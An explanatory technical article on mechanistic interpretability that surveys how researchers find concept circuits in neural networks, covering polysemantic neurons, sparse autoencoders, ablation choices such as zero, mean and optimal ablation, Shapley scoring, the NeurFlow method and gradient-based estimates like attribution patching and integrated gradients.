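# Finding concept circuits in neural networks from critical neurons and their interactions

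## Neurons, concepts and circuits

A neural network is a program made up of layers of simple numerical units called neurons. Training sets the strengths of the connections between them, and no engineer decides what any one neuron does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out after training. Researchers break a trained network into parts, propose a function for each part and then test the proposal, as described in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

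Some methods study individual neurons. Researchers look for the neurons whose removal most changes something the network does, measure how those neurons affect one another, and join them into a small diagram called a circuit, which they take to compute a recognisable concept such as "dog head" or "plural noun". To remove, or ablate, a neuron, they replace its value with one that carries no information about the input (often zero or an average) and run the rest of the network as usual.

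### Neurons and their activations

The word "neuron" covers slightly different things in image networks and language models.

In a convolutional network, a common design for image classifiers, each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers in its window by a fixed grid of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The output is a grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Because the same filter produces the whole grid, the whole channel counts as one neuron. Wheels in opposite corners of a photograph, for example, raise different entries of the same channel. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), an automated method for building concept circuits in image classifiers,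 follows this convention and also counts each unit of a fully connected layer as a neuron. A neuron's activation is its value on a given input. For a channel, that is a grid of values, which researchers can average when they need a single number.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Every layer adds to that vector twice. Attention adds information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLP expands the vector into a much longer list of hidden values, applying a nonlinear function, and then a matrix called the down projection shrinks the list back to the original length. Each entry in this list just before the down projection is a neuron. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 14,336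 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all.

Counting neurons before the down projection matters because the nonlinearity acts on each entry of the long list separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this makes training more likely to align meaningful properties with single entries. No comparable mechanism favors the individual coordinates of the MLP's output. A transformer neuron also has a separate activation at every token, so it can be important at the word "Dallas" and irrelevant two words later. Arora and colleagues therefore treat the same neuron at two positions as two different items.

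### Reading a concept from a neuron

Neurons don't come with labels, so researchers usually label one by running many inputs through the network and looking at those that activate it most strongly.

Cao and colleagues formalize this habit. They take the images that the network assigns to one class, such as "bee", and cut them into patches of several sizes, since small patches tend to hold simple features such as textures and large ones hold whole objects. They define a neuron's concept as the set of *k* patches that activate it most, where *k* is normally 50. A person or a language model that can read images later gives the set a label such as "petal". The concept also depends on the class, so the same neuron can have one concept for bee images and another for shark images.

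For language models, the inputs are passages of text, and a model usually writes the label. Arora and colleagues rely on neuron descriptions that were selected from 20 candidates for each neuron. The selected description was the one from which another model could best predict the neuron's activations.

The top of the list is weak evidence for a label because it covers only the extreme of the neuron's range, and much of the neuron's effect may come from moderate activations. Cao and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gathered more kinds of evidence in *Zoom In* before calling certain neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) "curve detectors". Images they optimised to maximise the neurons' activations showed curves. They also checked photographs that activated the neurons strongly or moderately, and tested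 artificial curves at many angles. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation fell while that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. They examined the weights coming into the neurons and the later neurons that used their output. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Even then, they did not rule out that the neurons also respond to some rare second stimulus. This much work on each neuron is impractical for a pipeline that labels thousands.

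### Polysemantic neurons

Often, the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron do not fit a single concept. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, 4e:55, with high activations for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The optimised images for this neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items, which suggests that it is not detecting a subtle property shared by cats and cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, call such neurons widespread in large language models. Sharkey and colleagues recount that early work on single neurons echoed the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that the individual neuron is the functional unit of the nervous system, and that researchers then found polysemantic neurons in both artificial and biological networks.

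A neuron that responds to several concepts is a poor unit of explanation. Suppose a researcher ablates 4e:55 and the network gets worse at recognising cats. The ablation has removed the signals for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts together, so the researcher cannot tell from the drop in accuracy which of them mattered. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that such a neuron confounds the causal paths of every concept it carries. Connections between such neurons are even harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections, which cannot be considered individually.

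Cao and colleagues respond by grouping neurons. They cluster each neuron's top 50 patches by similarity and put two neurons in the same group if they share a cluster, so a neuron with three clusters can belong to three groups. This helps with labelling, but ablating a group still ablates whole neurons, including their other meanings.

### Circuits traced by hand

A circuit is a small part of a network, drawn as nodes and edges. The nodes are neurons, or sometimes combinations of neurons. Each edge joins an earlier node to a later one and is labelled with a number. Olah and colleagues use the weight between two neurons in adjacent layers, or a small grid of weights in a convolutional network. Arora and colleagues instead use causal influence, which is how much the earlier neuron contributes to the later one on a particular input. Weights are fixed once training ends, but influence can change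 from one sentence to the next, and a large weight from a neuron that is seldom active has very little effect.

Researchers found the first circuits of this kind by reading weights by hand. The method in the slides for Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* is to understand the neurons correctly and then understand the weights that connect them, which he calls "not at all easy".

The car detector in *Zoom In* is the simplest case. It is a neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1, and its inputs include earlier neurons that detect windows and wheels. Each connection is a grid of weights that shows where a feature affects the car neuron's activation. Windows raise the activation at the top of the neuron's field of view and wheels raise it at the bottom, so one can read a rough description of a car from the weights.

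The dog-head circuit spans four layers. Over three of them, the network has two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have ignored direction more crudely, with a neuron that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They based their account on the weights and on their labels for the neurons. It could be tested by editing those weights and checking whether the predicted changes occur, but for the dog circuit they left that test to later work.

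In the layer after the car detector, the car signal spreads over a number of neurons that mainly respond to dogs, and no neuron cleanly detects cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and interpret it as a way for the network to use fewer neurons. A layer of *n* neurons can have only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell the signals apart. If they are right, polysemantic neurons are a normal product of training, and a method built on neurons has to account for them.

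### Learned features as an alternative to neurons

Many researchers decided to change the unit instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations of a larger one. It takes a vector of activations *x*, turns it into a much longer list of features *h*, and rebuilds *x* from that list:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}h + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

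Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the features, so that only a few are active on any one input, and ideally each of those stands for one concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random features with 100 random MLP neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. However, the reconstruction is imperfect, and Cirillo and colleagues warn that the features may not include the concept a researcher wants. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a feature may also hold only a fragment of a concept or merge several concepts.

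Research from 2026 has strengthened the case for studying neurons. Arora and colleagues report neuron circuits as small and as faithful as SAE circuits on a test of subject-verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts. One group of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". On 10.3% of held-out prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons accounts for the MLP contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The difference is real, but about nine in ten prompts still lack even this partial explanation. The results are also compatible with the finding about Claude 3 Sonnet, because the few neurons that matter most for a given behaviour can be interpretable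 even when a randomly chosen neuron is not.

### From hand tracing to a procedure

Tracing by hand is slow. Olah and colleagues speak of thousands of hours spent on individual neurons in one vision model. The obvious alternative is to let a computer try every possible set of neurons and keep the set whose removal does the most damage, but the arithmetic forbids it. The last block of ResNet50, one of the two classifiers that Cao and colleagues study, has 2,048 channels. The number of ways to choose 16 of them is

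$$\binom{2048}{16} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{39}$$

At a billion tests per second the search would take more than 10²³ years, and it would cover one layer.

The solution is to score neurons one at a time, which takes 2,048 tests, and keep the 16 with the highest scores. Cao and colleagues do this with a gradient-based score instead of the tests. For the neuron they are trying to explain, the target neuron, they want to find the set of neurons in the previous layer whose joint removal most changes its top patches. They call these its core concept neurons. Because they rank neurons individually, the highest-ranked neurons may not be that set. If two neurons can compensate for each other, removing either one alone does little, so both get low scores and the ranking misses a pair that matters a great deal.

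With that shortcut, the work has four steps. Each step operates only on what the previous one kept, so a neuron dropped in the first step cannot return.

1. Find the critical neurons. The inputs are a trained network, a set of examples and a behaviour in measurable form, such as the probability of the class "bee" or the gap between the model's scores for "is" and "are". Each neuron gets a score for how much its ablation changes that behaviour, or a cheaper estimate from gradients. The output is a short list of neurons. In NeurFlow the behaviour is the response of a target neuron, so a core concept neuron need not be critical to the network's final answer.

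2. Measure interactions. This step takes the short list and returns numbers for pairs. One such number is influence, the directed effect of an earlier neuron on a later one. Another is the interaction term, which is the damage from ablating two neurons together minus the sum of the damages from ablating each alone. The short list keeps this affordable: 16 neurons form 120 pairs, while the full layer of 2,048 has about 2.1 million.

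3. Group and connect. Here the researcher combines the neurons, the pairwise numbers and each neuron's top-activating inputs. The output is the circuit itself, with neurons or groups of neurons as nodes, influences as edges and a name on each node. Those names are what turn a circuit into a concept circuit.

4. Test the result. The researcher takes the finished circuit, together with inputs that played no part in building it, and ablates everything outside it to see how much of the behaviour remains. Ablating the circuit itself should then destroy the behaviour and leave others intact. The output is a set of measurements that can count against the circuit, including against the names on its nodes.

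## Finding critical neurons by removing them

The most direct way to find critical neurons is to ablate neurons one at a time. A researcher measures a behaviour on a set of examples, ablates one neuron and measures again. After doing this for every neuron in a layer, they rank the neurons by the size of the change and keep the top of the list. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the network's average error on the examples, the score of neuron $A$ in network $M$ is

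$$\Delta(M, A) = \mathcal{P}(M^{\setminus A}) - \mathcal{P}(M)$$

where $M^{\setminus A}$ is the network with $A$ ablated. The formula leaves two things open, the error measure and the replacement value, and either can change which neurons reach the top.

### Choosing what to measure

For an image classifier, the obvious measure is performance over all its classes. A dispute from 2018 shows how much this can hide. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks depend most on the neurons that respond mainly to one class. They gave each neuron a selectivity index:

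$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 8 on bees and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6.

Morcos and colleagues then ablated the neurons and compared the damage with the selectivity index. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading. However, they measured selectivity only for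 classes and left open whether the same holds for features such as fur or wheels.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that ablating a neuron does reduce accuracy, but the loss is concentrated in a few classes. In one of their networks, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they ablated a neuron that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. The overall figure barely changed because it averages over 365 classes, so a 23-point drop in one class lowers it by about 0.06 points.

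Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the earlier finding that a neuron's selectivity does not predict how much its removal lowers overall accuracy. It did predict the largest drop in any single class, but the largest of 365 per-class changes can look big even when most of them are noise. As a control, they rotated the layer's activations to get random directions and ablated those. Ablating real neurons lowered accuracy on particular classes more than ablating random directions did, which is good evidence that the specialisation is real.

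The two results are therefore compatible, and someone looking for a bee circuit should measure performance on bees. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) later pointed out that ablating a neuron in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating such neurons does more damage early in training than later, so a neuron's score applies only to the stage of training at which it was measured.

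Researchers can also choose whether to compare the ablated network with the correct answers or with the original network's own predictions. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the original network's predictions. They imagine a model that finds a good answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. The part that adds the noise looks irrelevant when measured against the correct answers, but a comparison with the original predictions reveals that it affects what the model does.

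### Choosing a replacement value

An example shows why the replacement matters. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 over a varied set of inputs and rises to 6 on images that contain a certain concept. If its weight to the output is 0.5, it contributes 3 units to the output on those images.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which removes all 3 units from the output, while mean ablation sets it to 5, which removes only 0.5. The neuron contributes the other 2.5 units on a typical input whether or not the concept is present, so they carry no information about the concept. Zero ablation still counts them in the neuron's score.

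Resampled ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random. If that activation is 3, the output loses 1.5 units, and if it is 8, the output gains 1. Over many draws the average loss is again 0.5, but any single draw can differ a lot from that average, so the researcher needs enough draws to get a stable score.

The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. If the same neuron is inactive on an image, zero ablation changes nothing and the neuron scores 0, but mean ablation raises the output by 2.5 units. Mean ablation gives the better answer if the neuron's inactivity was informative, as with a neuron that normally activates when an image contains no animal.

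The effect of mean ablation depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. If they are all concept images, the mean is 6 and the ablation changes nothing. In language models, the effect also depends on token position. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each position, but only the longest prompts reach the last positions. A mean at one of these positions could come from a single prompt, and would then identify that prompt, so they pool the late positions.

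Another problem with setting a neuron's activation to zero is that the neuron may never be near zero in normal use. Suppose its activation never falls below 4. During training, the weights and biases of later layers adapted to that range, so a value of 0 gives them a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. Later neurons may switch on or off as a result, and the network may fail for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

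Li and Janson distinguish "deletion", the loss of information, from "spoofing", the arrival of misleading information. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappears, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. The classifier loses the same information in both cases, so the additional loss in the second case comes from spoofing. Resampled ablation is prone to spoofing even though it inserts only values that the neuron really takes.

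Zero is still the better choice in some networks. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods in their CIFAR-10 networks and found mean ablation significantly more damaging, so they used zero throughout. One possible reason is that many neurons with a ReLU output zero most of the time. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes, while 0 is its usual value. Zero also suits networks trained with dropout, which sets random neurons to zero during training, so the later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. However, dropout also encourages the network to spread the same information over many neurons, and Zhou and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the damage from ablating any one of them.

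### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose to search for the replacement value that does the least damage. They call this optimal ablation. For a component $A$ and a set of examples $\mathcal{D}$, the replacement is the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where $M_A(X, a)$ is the network's output on input $X$ with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the original.

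A constant carries no information about the input, so every constant removes the same amount of information. If one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Replacements drawn at random, independently of the input, also carry no information about it. Their expected loss is an average of the losses from many constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. The optimal constant therefore gives the lowest score of any method that removes all information about the input, including zero, mean and resampled ablation.

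No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and use gradient descent to adjust the constant in small steps that lower the loss. They tested the method on GPT-2-small, a language model from OpenAI, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated 156 components one at a time and compared the scores with those from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matched prompt. Here the matched prompt is the same sentence with other names, so little changes apart from the information under study.

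| Ablation | Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's damage (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | Value from another random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | Constant that does the least damage | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, Li and Janson attribute about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation to spoofing. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, which matters more here because the search for critical neurons uses only the ranking. Counterfactual ablation is a useful comparison but an imperfect standard, since a replacement from a matched prompt may still contain information about the original.

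The 156 components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, each far larger than a neuron. The advantage over the mean may be smaller for single neurons, because a change to one neuron is usually small and networks respond more nearly linearly to small changes. The mean is already the best constant when the rest of the network responds linearly to the component and error is measured by squared distance, as in the example with the weight of 0.5.

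Compute is a bigger obstacle. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also uses optimal ablation and trains each constant for up to 1,000 steps on batches of 20 examples. Training a constant this way for each of the 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B could require processing about 9 billion examples.

Optimal ablation also needs varied examples. If every example is a photograph of a bee, the constant that does the least damage is one that signals "bee", so even a perfect bee detector gets a score near zero. A mean taken over concept images only has the same problem. The problem arises easily when building a concept circuit, because the natural examples for a bee circuit are photographs of bees.

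### Ranking the neurons that matter to the output

Ranking neurons by score is simple, but ablating one neuron at a time can miss neurons that compensate for each other. *Selectivity considered harmful* gives this redundancy as a reason conclusions from single ablations can mislead.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, address the problem by measuring each neuron's effect in many partly ablated versions of the network. They borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among the players. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ neurons and $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the neurons in $S$ are working, the score of neuron $i$ is

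$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

One can estimate $\phi_i$ by ablating the neurons one after another in a random order and recording how much performance falls when neuron $i$ is removed. The average drop over many random orders approaches $\phi_i$. If either of two neurons is enough for a behaviour, ablating only one doesn't reduce performance, but this formula gives each neuron half the credit.

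Ghorbani and Zou replace each ablated neuron's output with its mean to preserve the layer's average signal. The exact sum has exponentially many terms, so they estimate it with two shortcuts. They stop ablating once the network has lost nearly all its performance, and they take further samples only for neurons that might still belong in the top group. In a network with 2,976 neurons, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples for most neurons from around 100,000 to under 10,000.

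They applied the method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 neurons before its output layer. Ablating the 10 neurons with the highest scores lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Ablating 20 random neurons made no difference. To find neurons for a single class, they used performance on that class as $V$ and excluded the 20% of neurons that contributed most to overall accuracy. For the class "carousel", ablating the top 10 of the remaining neurons lowered accuracy on carousels to 20%. In the four classes they show, ablating neurons in this order lowered performance on the class more than ranking them by the effect of ablating each one alone, without much loss in overall performance.

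Some neurons have negative scores, meaning the network does better without them. Ghorbani and Zou studied a network that classifies gender from photographs, and scored its neurons by their contribution to accuracy on a balanced set of faces. Ablating the neurons with the most negative scores raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Ranking neurons by the absolute size of their effect mixes harmful neurons with helpful ones, so researchers who do this need to keep the sign to tell them apart.

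Unlike single ablation, the Shapley value measures a neuron's average contribution across networks with random parts missing, most of which perform badly. It is suited to finding a set of neurons to ablate together, but it doesn't predict what the intact network would lose if one neuron failed.

Other methods avoid running the ablations. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) uses zero ablation to define a neuron's marginal contribution, which is the absolute change in the output when the neuron's activation becomes 0. Calculating this exactly for every neuron takes a lot of computation, so the method, NeuronMCT, estimates it with a Taylor approximation, which extrapolates from the slope of the output at the current activation. As with zero ablation, a neuron that is silent on the input always scores 0. *NeuCEPT* (2022) looks for the neurons behind a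 local group of predictions. It interprets their importance in terms of information and provides a guarantee on precision, the share of the selected neurons that are truly critical.

A neuron can affect several later neurons and still have little effect on the output. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) traces the separate paths from one early neuron through later neurons to the output. On some inputs, the neuron's net contribution was small even though the individual paths were about as strong as on inputs where its net contribution was large. Some paths raised the output and others lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled. An ablation that measures only the change in output would rank this neuron low on those inputs, even though several later neurons depend on it.

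### Ranking the neurons that matter to a target neuron

To build a circuit, a researcher needs to know which earlier neurons a given later neuron depends on, and NeurFlow therefore measures effects on a target neuron. If $\mathcal{V}_a$ is the concept of target neuron $a$, meaning its top $k$ image patches, Cao and colleagues define its core concept neurons as

$$\mathbb{S}_a = \arg\min_{S \subseteq \mathbb{S},\; |S| \le \tau} \left| \mathcal{V}_a^{\overline{S}} \cap \mathcal{V}_a \right|$$

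where $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of all neurons in the previous layer and $\mathcal{V}_a^{\overline{S}}$ is the target's new set of top patches after the ablation of $S$. In words, the core concept neurons are the set of at most $\tau$ earlier neurons whose removal leaves the fewest of the target's original top patches in place. Dividing the number of remaining patches by $k$ gives a loss between 0 and 1, and a lower loss means that the ablated set mattered more.

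Suppose the target neuron's top 50 patches mostly show petals. The researcher ablates 16 neurons in the previous layer, runs all the patches again and takes the new top 50. If 12 of the original patches are still there, the loss is the share that remain, 12/50 = 0.24. Cao and colleagues use roughly 2,500 patches for a class, so a random choice of 50 would contain one of the originals on average, for a loss of 0.02. A loss of 0.24 therefore indicates a large change in the target's ranking, although more of the original patches remain than would be expected by chance.

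The loss depends on which patches rank highest, but not on how strongly they activate the target. If an ablation halved the target's activation on every patch, the top 50 would stay the same and the loss would be 1, the value for neurons that don't matter at all, even though the target's contribution to the next layer would have halved. The loss can also fall when the concept hasn't recognisably changed. Cao and colleagues cut their patches with a sliding window, so neighbouring patches overlap by half, and an original patch can lose its place to a neighbour that shows the same petal.

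The number of top patches, $k$, seems to matter less. When Cao and colleagues varied it between 30 and 190, an average of at least 14 of the 16 core concept neurons matched those found with $k$ = 50.

### How close the selected sets come to the best

Cao and colleagues could not search every possible set of neurons, so they took the $\tau$ neurons with the highest scores from integrated gradients. This method adds up the target's sensitivity to a neuron as that neuron's activation rises from zero. They then tested whether the selected sets were close to optimal. For each layer, they picked 50 target neurons from ten classes and set $\tau$ to 10, 30 and 50. They compared the selected set for each target with 100 random sets of the same size, for a total of 15,000 comparisons per layer in each of two classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. On average, the selected sets had a lower loss in every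 layer tested. A random set did better in only a few cases, and by a negligible margin.

This shows that the score carries information about which neurons matter, but beating random sets doesn't show that the selected set is close to the best one. In a layer with 2,048 neurons, a random set of ten has only about a 5% chance of containing even one of the best ten, so almost any sensible score would beat it. A selected set could miss half of the best neurons and still beat nearly every random set.

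A stronger test would be to swap selected neurons for others one at a time and see whether the loss falls. Another would be to build a comparison set greedily, adding at each step the neuron whose ablation does the most further damage. Zhou and colleagues used this kind of greedy search for whole classes and found that ablating the ten most damaging neurons lowered a class's accuracy by more than 40% on average. Very small sets could be tested exhaustively. A layer of 256 neurons has only 32,640 pairs, so a researcher could test them all and see how often the score finds the best pair.

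Cao and colleagues report one comparison with a stronger baseline, the older practice of choosing the neurons with the largest weights to the target. For each of 100 target neurons, they selected 16 neurons by each method and compared the losses. NeurFlow's loss was lower by an average of 0.082 in ResNet50 and 0.013 in GoogLeNet. With 50 top patches, this is a difference of about four patches in ResNet50 and less than one in GoogLeNet, so choosing neurons by weight did nearly as well in GoogLeNet. A practical advantage of NeurFlow's score is that it also works between layers that are not directly connected, where no single weight links a neuron to the target.

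They also measured the overlap between their core concept neurons and the critical neurons that other methods find for the output, using the F1 score. Every method selected the same number of neurons, so the F1 score is the fraction of neurons that two sets share.

| Methods compared | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| NeurFlow and NeuronMCT | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| NeurFlow and NeuCEPT | 0.49 | 0.56 |
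| NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The overlap with NeuronMCT suggests that neurons that matter to a target often also matter to the output. NeurFlow's procedure makes this likely, because it starts at the output neuron for a class and works backwards. Both methods also rely on gradients and may share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. NeuCEPT takes a different approach and agrees with each of them on only about half of the neurons.

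Overlap alone cannot show which method is right where they differ, so Cao and colleagues ablated the two most active groups of critical neurons that each method found for misclassified images in one layer of ResNet50. For the classes "bald eagle" and "great white shark", ablating NeurFlow's groups changed the predicted probabilities substantially, while ablating NeuCEPT's left them unchanged. For "bee", both methods found groups whose ablation altered the prediction. The comparison favours NeurFlow, but it covers only three classes and one layer.

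## Estimating the effect of removal from gradients

Ablating neurons one at a time requires a separate run of the network for each neuron. Scoring all 459,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on 300 sentences would take about 138 million runs, and scoring each token position separately would take several times as many. Researchers can instead estimate the same effects from gradients, using a few passes per sentence.

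The saving comes from the backward pass, which developers also use to train networks. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to find how fast the output changes as each neuron's activation changes. This rate of change is the neuron's gradient, and one backward pass gives the gradients of all the neurons.

### Activation times gradient

Let $m$ be the measured behaviour, $a$ a neuron's activation and $r$ the value that replaces it. If the gradient stayed the same all the way from $a$ to $r$, ablation would lower the behaviour by

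$$m(a) - m(r) \approx (a - r)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

For zero ablation, $r$ is 0 and the estimate is the activation times the gradient. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order Taylor approximation, which extends the current slope in a straight line. For a channel, the estimate is the sum of this product over every position in the grid.

The neuron from the earlier example had an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.5 to the output, so its gradient is 0.5. The estimated effect of zero ablation is 6 × 0.5 = 3. For mean ablation with a mean of 5, the estimate is (6 − 5) × 0.5 = 0.5. Both estimates are exact because the output depends linearly on this neuron.

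In language models, researchers often take $r$ from a matched prompt with a different answer. Activation patching makes the replacement and measures its effect, while attribution patching estimates the effect from gradients. The estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many neurons there are.

The estimate fails when the slope changes between $a$ and $r$. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU that first subtracts 10 from its input. If the input is 11, the output is 1 and the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 11, but removing the input lowers the output by only 1. The estimate is too low when a response has levelled off. If a later neuron computes min(1, *x*) and *x* is 2, the gradient is 0 and so is the estimate, but removing *x* lowers the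 output from 1 to 0.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied where such bends occur in language models. They write the true effect of changing an activation by $\delta$ as

$$m(a+\delta) - m(a) = \delta\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} + \frac{1}{2}\delta^2\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial a^2} + \text{remainder}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second term depends on how quickly the slope changes, and it accounts for most of the error. The neuron's own activation function is known, but Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between its curvature and the curvature of the whole path to the output. Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates gave errors above 750%, larger than without the correction. The relevant curvature comes mostly from later layers, and calculating it takes another backward pass through the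 whole network.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with an average over many points. The researcher scales the activation up from zero in small steps, calculates the gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the full activation:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\text{scaled by } \alpha} d\alpha$$

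The formula can mean scaling neuron $i$ alone, with the other neurons left at their normal values, or scaling all the neurons in the layer together. An example from Shrikumar and colleagues shows why the difference matters.

Suppose a later neuron computes min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), and both inputs are 1. The sum is 2, and the output is constant for sums above 1, so the gradient with respect to each input is 0. Ablating either input alone leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays at 1. Ablating both reduces the output to 0.

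If we scale *x*₁ alone from 0 to 1 while *x*₂ stays at 1, the sum goes from 1 to 2. The output stays at 1 throughout, so the average gradient is 0 and *x*₁ gets a score of 0. If we scale both inputs together, the sum goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Each input then gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full output of 1.

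Adding up the gradient while scaling one neuron alone always gives the effect of ablating it, because the slopes along a path add up to the total change between its ends. Like single ablation, this method therefore misses neurons that can substitute for each other. Scaling those neurons together divides the credit between them, and in this example it gives the same result as the Shapley value.

A drawback of sharing credit is that a necessary input can get a score of 0. Suppose the later neuron computes min(*x*₁, *x*₂), so it responds only when both inputs are present, and that *x*₁ is 3 and *x*₂ is 2. Ablating either input reduces the output from 2 to 0. But when both are scaled together, *x*₂ is always smaller, so it gets all the credit and *x*₁ gets a score of 0. The table compares the scores for *x*₁ in these examples.

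| Later neuron computes | Activations | Real effect of ablating *x*₁ | Activation times gradient | Integrated gradients, *x*₁ alone | Integrated gradients, all inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| min(*x*₁, *x*₂) | 3 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| max(0, *x*₁ − 10) | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The two variants also differ in how much compute they need. Scaling neurons together takes a few passes for a whole layer, while scaling each one alone takes a few passes per neuron, which is more than running the ablation it estimates. Zhang and Wang scale each attention head alone, and they estimate that ten steps per head takes about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters. Ten steps may also be too few, since this method still had an error of about 41% on a factual recall task in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google.

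Papers do not always make clear which variant they use. In NeurFlow, Cao and colleagues score an earlier neuron by its integrated gradients to the target neuron, computed in 50 steps and summed over the target's top patches. Their formula shows only the earlier neuron's activation being scaled and does not specify whether the rest of the layer is scaled too. If only that neuron is scaled, the score is very close to the change in the target's activation when the neuron is set to zero.

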